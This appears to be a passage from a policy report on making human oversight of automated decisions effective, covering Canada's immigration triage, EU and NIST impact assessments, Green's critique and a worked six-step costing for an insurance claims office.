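Hiding the analysis is sensible because wrong advice strongly influences reviewers in experiments. But an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can work out that the software didn't approve the application. Officers who mostly see complex cases will refuse more often, and may come to expect refusals. The department could test for this in the same way as an insurer, because it already has officers fully review some of the files its software would approve. The 2022 document doesn't give the number of these checks or their results.

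Ziaie Moayyed also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that average includes routine files, officers may spend longer on complex ones. But two minutes would not be enough to read bank statements, an employer's letter and a travel history carefully.

Applicants can rarely tell what happened to their file. In Reddit discussions studied by Das and colleagues, one user said a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour layover was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. The post doesn't show whether software, haste or something else in the file led to the refusal. Applicants can ask for reconsideration or go to court, but another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told New Canadian Media that they have no formal way to challenge the sorting itself. In 2024 the Federal Court held that using algorithms to process applications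 is not in itself unfair. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the sorting produces uneven outcomes, so the critics' concern is plausible but unproven.

### Thin evidence on compliance

There is little public evidence of how well departments follow the directive. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries contained little information about staff training or how much discretion people kept. The study did not audit compliance. Readers also can't infer the number of missing assessments from the number of entries, because the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about clients.

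IRCC says it has published more assessments than any other federal body. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, puts the total at seven by December 2023. But its record has gaps. The expert review published with the visa assessment dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive asks for. The electronic travel authorization system has no assessment because the department built it before the requirement. It has therefore had less of this scrutiny than the visa system, even though only the travel authorization system can approve people without an officer.

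The draft amendments would require a senior official to approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before the system goes into use. The Secretariat could then check the summary, but the department would still be describing its own system, as Human Services did with Robodebt.

### European assessments and an American decision point

The EU requires two kinds of impact assessment. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a decision point in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

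| Procedure | Who must do it | When | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions about clients | At the start of design and again before use | Yes, if the person or body responsible withholds approval |
| EU data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Before they use the data | Yes, the data protection authority can forbid the use |
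| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use, from December 2027 | Not by itself |
| NIST's go or no-go decision | Nobody | Before design, development or deployment | Yes, if the organisation decides to stop |

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection assessment whenever an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results, even if a person makes the final decision. In the assessment, the organisation must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong, and how it will reduce the risk. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases.

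The weakness is that the organisation judges its own safeguards. If a company convinces itself that a thirty-second human review removes the risk, it never has to consult the authority, although the authority can still investigate later.

Article 27 of the AI Act, on fundamental rights, covers oversight more directly. The organisation must describe whom the system may harm, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the duty applies to users that are public bodies or provide public services. It also applies to companies that use AI to score individuals' credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. All these organisations must notify the market surveillance authority of the result but do not need its permission.

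An assessment just before first use may come too late to change much, because the organisation has already bought the system. The organisation may also find that it lacks the information its overseers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company building a recruitment tool on another firm's AI model may not get enough technical detail, which also makes it harder for the employer to oversee the tool. The employer should ask for this information before signing the contract.

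NIST's framework has better timing but no legal force. An organisation first describes the system's purpose, benefits, costs and risks, and how people will oversee it. It then makes an initial decision whether to go ahead, and after measuring the risks it decides again whether development or deployment should proceed. An organisation that writes "no-go" into its own approval rules could stop a project before spending much money on it, but a manager who wants the savings can ignore the advice.

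### Green's demand for evidence

None of these procedures requires proof that people can oversee a system effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies can also do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

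Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process. Under this rule, Canada would have to test whether officers catch a level III system's mistakes, rather than assume the system is safe because an officer makes the final decision.

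The main objections are cost and delay. A small town may lack the staff to run experiments, and people waiting for a benefit or a prescription suffer if a better system arrives a year late. The existing human process may also be slow, inconsistent or unfair, and nobody had to prove that it worked.

These are good reasons to compare the new system with current practice rather than perfection, and to ask for less evidence where errors do little harm, but weaker reasons to skip the test. For common decisions, an agency can run the test on past cases while staff work as usual, so it need not delay applications. Several towns that buy the same software can share the cost of testing its accuracy, though each should check its own reviewers. Green's proposal is harder to apply to rare emergencies, such as those in the cockpit.

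### When effective oversight is not feasible

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers must get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an action that can still prevent the harm. A sleeping pilot, for example, may have the authority and skill to deal with a loss of cabin pressure but no time to use them.

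The framework includes a template for describing the task, the overseers and what they can do. When researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found that two people were responsible for oversight and each might leave a problem to the other. A project team can use the template to find such a gap before anyone builds the system.

Gaube and colleagues also ask what should happen when effective oversight is impossible or infeasible. They note that checking outputs in real time may be infeasible when several AI agents interact. Their framework also includes slower forms of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases or compliance staff enforce the rules. In one example, a hospital limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients after reviewing its errors.

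This slower oversight can be enough if the errors are mild and the organisation can reverse them. It comes too late for the first people harmed by a serious error, and it does not satisfy a law that requires a person to decide each case. If nobody can do the required check in time, the organisation should leave the decision to people or not build the system.

### Step 1: find the decisions a person must make

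A project team can combine these rules with the lessons of the earlier cases in a six-step procedure. The team should finish the procedure before it signs a contract or promises savings.

The claims office from earlier handles 100,000 claims a year. Its staff cost €40 an hour, and the system would cost €250,000 a year. In the business case, letting software decide every claim would save €550,000, but in this example the law reserves refusals for staff.

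The team should list every decision the system will make, including partial and temporary ones, and ask its lawyers in writing about each. The lawyers need to see the intended design, because advice on a vague description may not apply to what the team builds. If the office is in the EU, it will probably need a data protection impact assessment too.

Suppose staff currently refuse 12% of claims outright and pay another 10% only in part. The lawyers advise that a partial payment also counts as a refusal, so staff must decide about 22,000 claims a year. The software cannot predict exactly which claims staff would refuse, so it must refer every claim it would not pay in full to them. In a test on past files, this comes to 30,000 claims, about 8,000 of which staff would pay in full.

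### Step 2: list what that person must catch, and how fast

Before a refusal letter goes out, the reviewer has to catch documents the software misread and exclusions that do not apply, and hear explanations that are not in the file. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The claims reviewer must therefore be able to phone the claimant.

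The team should also watch how staff handle the claims that software will approve. Staff may notice that two claims include the same receipt, or that a family's flooded home is unsafe to sleep in. Software can probably find the duplicate receipt, and a check the next day may be soon enough. The family needs help from a person within hours, so the system has to send such claims to staff immediately, even if it could approve the payment.

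### Step 3: measure honest review time

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report on automated decisions, advises that human review be "timely, meaningful, and competent". The office can find out how long such a review takes by giving reviewers past claims with known errors and varying the time per claim.

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the errors in 5 minutes, 65% in 10, 80% in 15 and 81% in 20. Fifteen minutes is then a reasonable choice, because reviewers catch almost no more errors with extra time. This is longer than the current average of 12 minutes because the software handles the easy claims and leaves the difficult ones to reviewers. A team that budgets for the old average will have too few reviewers.

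The office should run this test before it sets a productivity target, because reviewers who know the target may work faster in the test than they should. Gaube and colleagues also warn that targets rewarding quick acceptance of AI outputs can undermine oversight.

### Step 4: recompute the benefit

The team can now correct the business case, one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly saving |
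|---|---|
| Software decides every claim | €550,000 |
| Staff decide outright refusals (12,000 claims) | €454,000 |
| Staff also decide partial payments (22,000) | €374,000 |
| Staff decide every claim the software would not pay in full (30,000) | €310,000 |
| Each of those claims takes 15 minutes, not 12 | €250,000 |
| Staff also check 1,400 automatic approvals and 300 planted claims | about €236,000 |

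The office keeps about 43% of the promised saving. The remaining work takes about 7,900 hours a year, or 4.9 full-time posts, compared with 12.5 today. A plan to cut ten posts would therefore leave too few people to do the reviews, even though the project still saves money.

The table assumes the software is as accurate as staff. If a wrong payment costs €400 on average, 590 extra wrong payments a year would cancel the saving. That is about 0.8% of the 70,000 claims the software pays by itself.

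The office can test this on past claims before it buys the system. Suppose staff wrongly pay 3% of such claims, so the software's error rate must stay below about 3.8%. If experts check 300 of the software's approvals and find nine errors, the error rate is 3%, but the true rate could still be about 5%. If they check 2,000 and find 60 errors, the true rate is probably no higher than about 3.7%. Checking 2,000 claims at 12 minutes each costs €16,000, which is little compared with the system's €250,000 a year.

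### Step 5: choose a response

The office can **lower the target** from 100% to 70% of claims and accept a saving of €236,000. This is probably its best choice if the test on past claims goes well.

**The decision can be split further.** Software could collect the documents for the 30,000 claims that staff decide. Saving three minutes per claim would be worth another €60,000 a year. The software should not suggest a refusal unless tests show that reviewers still catch its mistakes.

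**Changing the legal route.** Some refusals may be unnecessary. If the disputed amount is less than the €10 a review costs, the office can pay the claim in full, as long as it watches for people who exploit this. It should not relabel refusals as "requests for more information" and let them expire, because the claimant would still get no money and no person would have made the decision.

If the test leaves doubt about the software's accuracy, the office can gather evidence by starting with one simple type of claim, such as broken windscreens, and having staff read each approval before payment. It should not count any savings on those claims during this stage.

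If an authority has the power to suspend the rule on refusals, the office could **seek a waiver**, as in Utah, and use it to find out whether software makes fewer wrong refusals than staff.

The office should stop if the software would make more than 590 extra wrong payments a year and nobody can reduce them. It should also stop if the project is worthwhile only at the original €550,000.

### Step 6: record who accepted the choice and what would change it

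The person who accepts the remaining risk should be senior enough to stop the project, and their bonus should not depend on its savings. Canada's draft gives this job to more senior people as the level rises. An Ontario ministry that wants an exemption from the province's AI directive must put its reasons in a business case, which a cabinet committee must approve.

The executive responsible for claims could sign a short record containing the full legal advice, the measured review time, the expected number of errors and the number of reviewers the claims office will keep. The record should also state that if staff fall behind, for example after a storm, refusals wait until a person has reviewed them, so that a manager can't quietly cut the review to thirty seconds.

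The record should also include limits that trigger a change. The office might restore human review of approvals if wrong payments exceed 3.8%, and give reviewers more time or better information if they catch less than 70% of planted errors. The planned check of 1,400 approvals would not reliably detect such a rise in wrong payments, because finding about 54 errors instead of 42 could easily be chance. Checking 5,000 approvals in the first year would be much more reliable and cost about €29,000 more.

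A higher target would need separate evidence. Staff pay about 8,000 of the claims they review in full. If a new version of the software can identify these claims, and experts find no more errors among its approvals than among those of staff, the office could automate them, saving up to €80,000 more and bringing the automated share to 78%. The other 22% are refusals, so the office should not plan to go higher unless the law changes.
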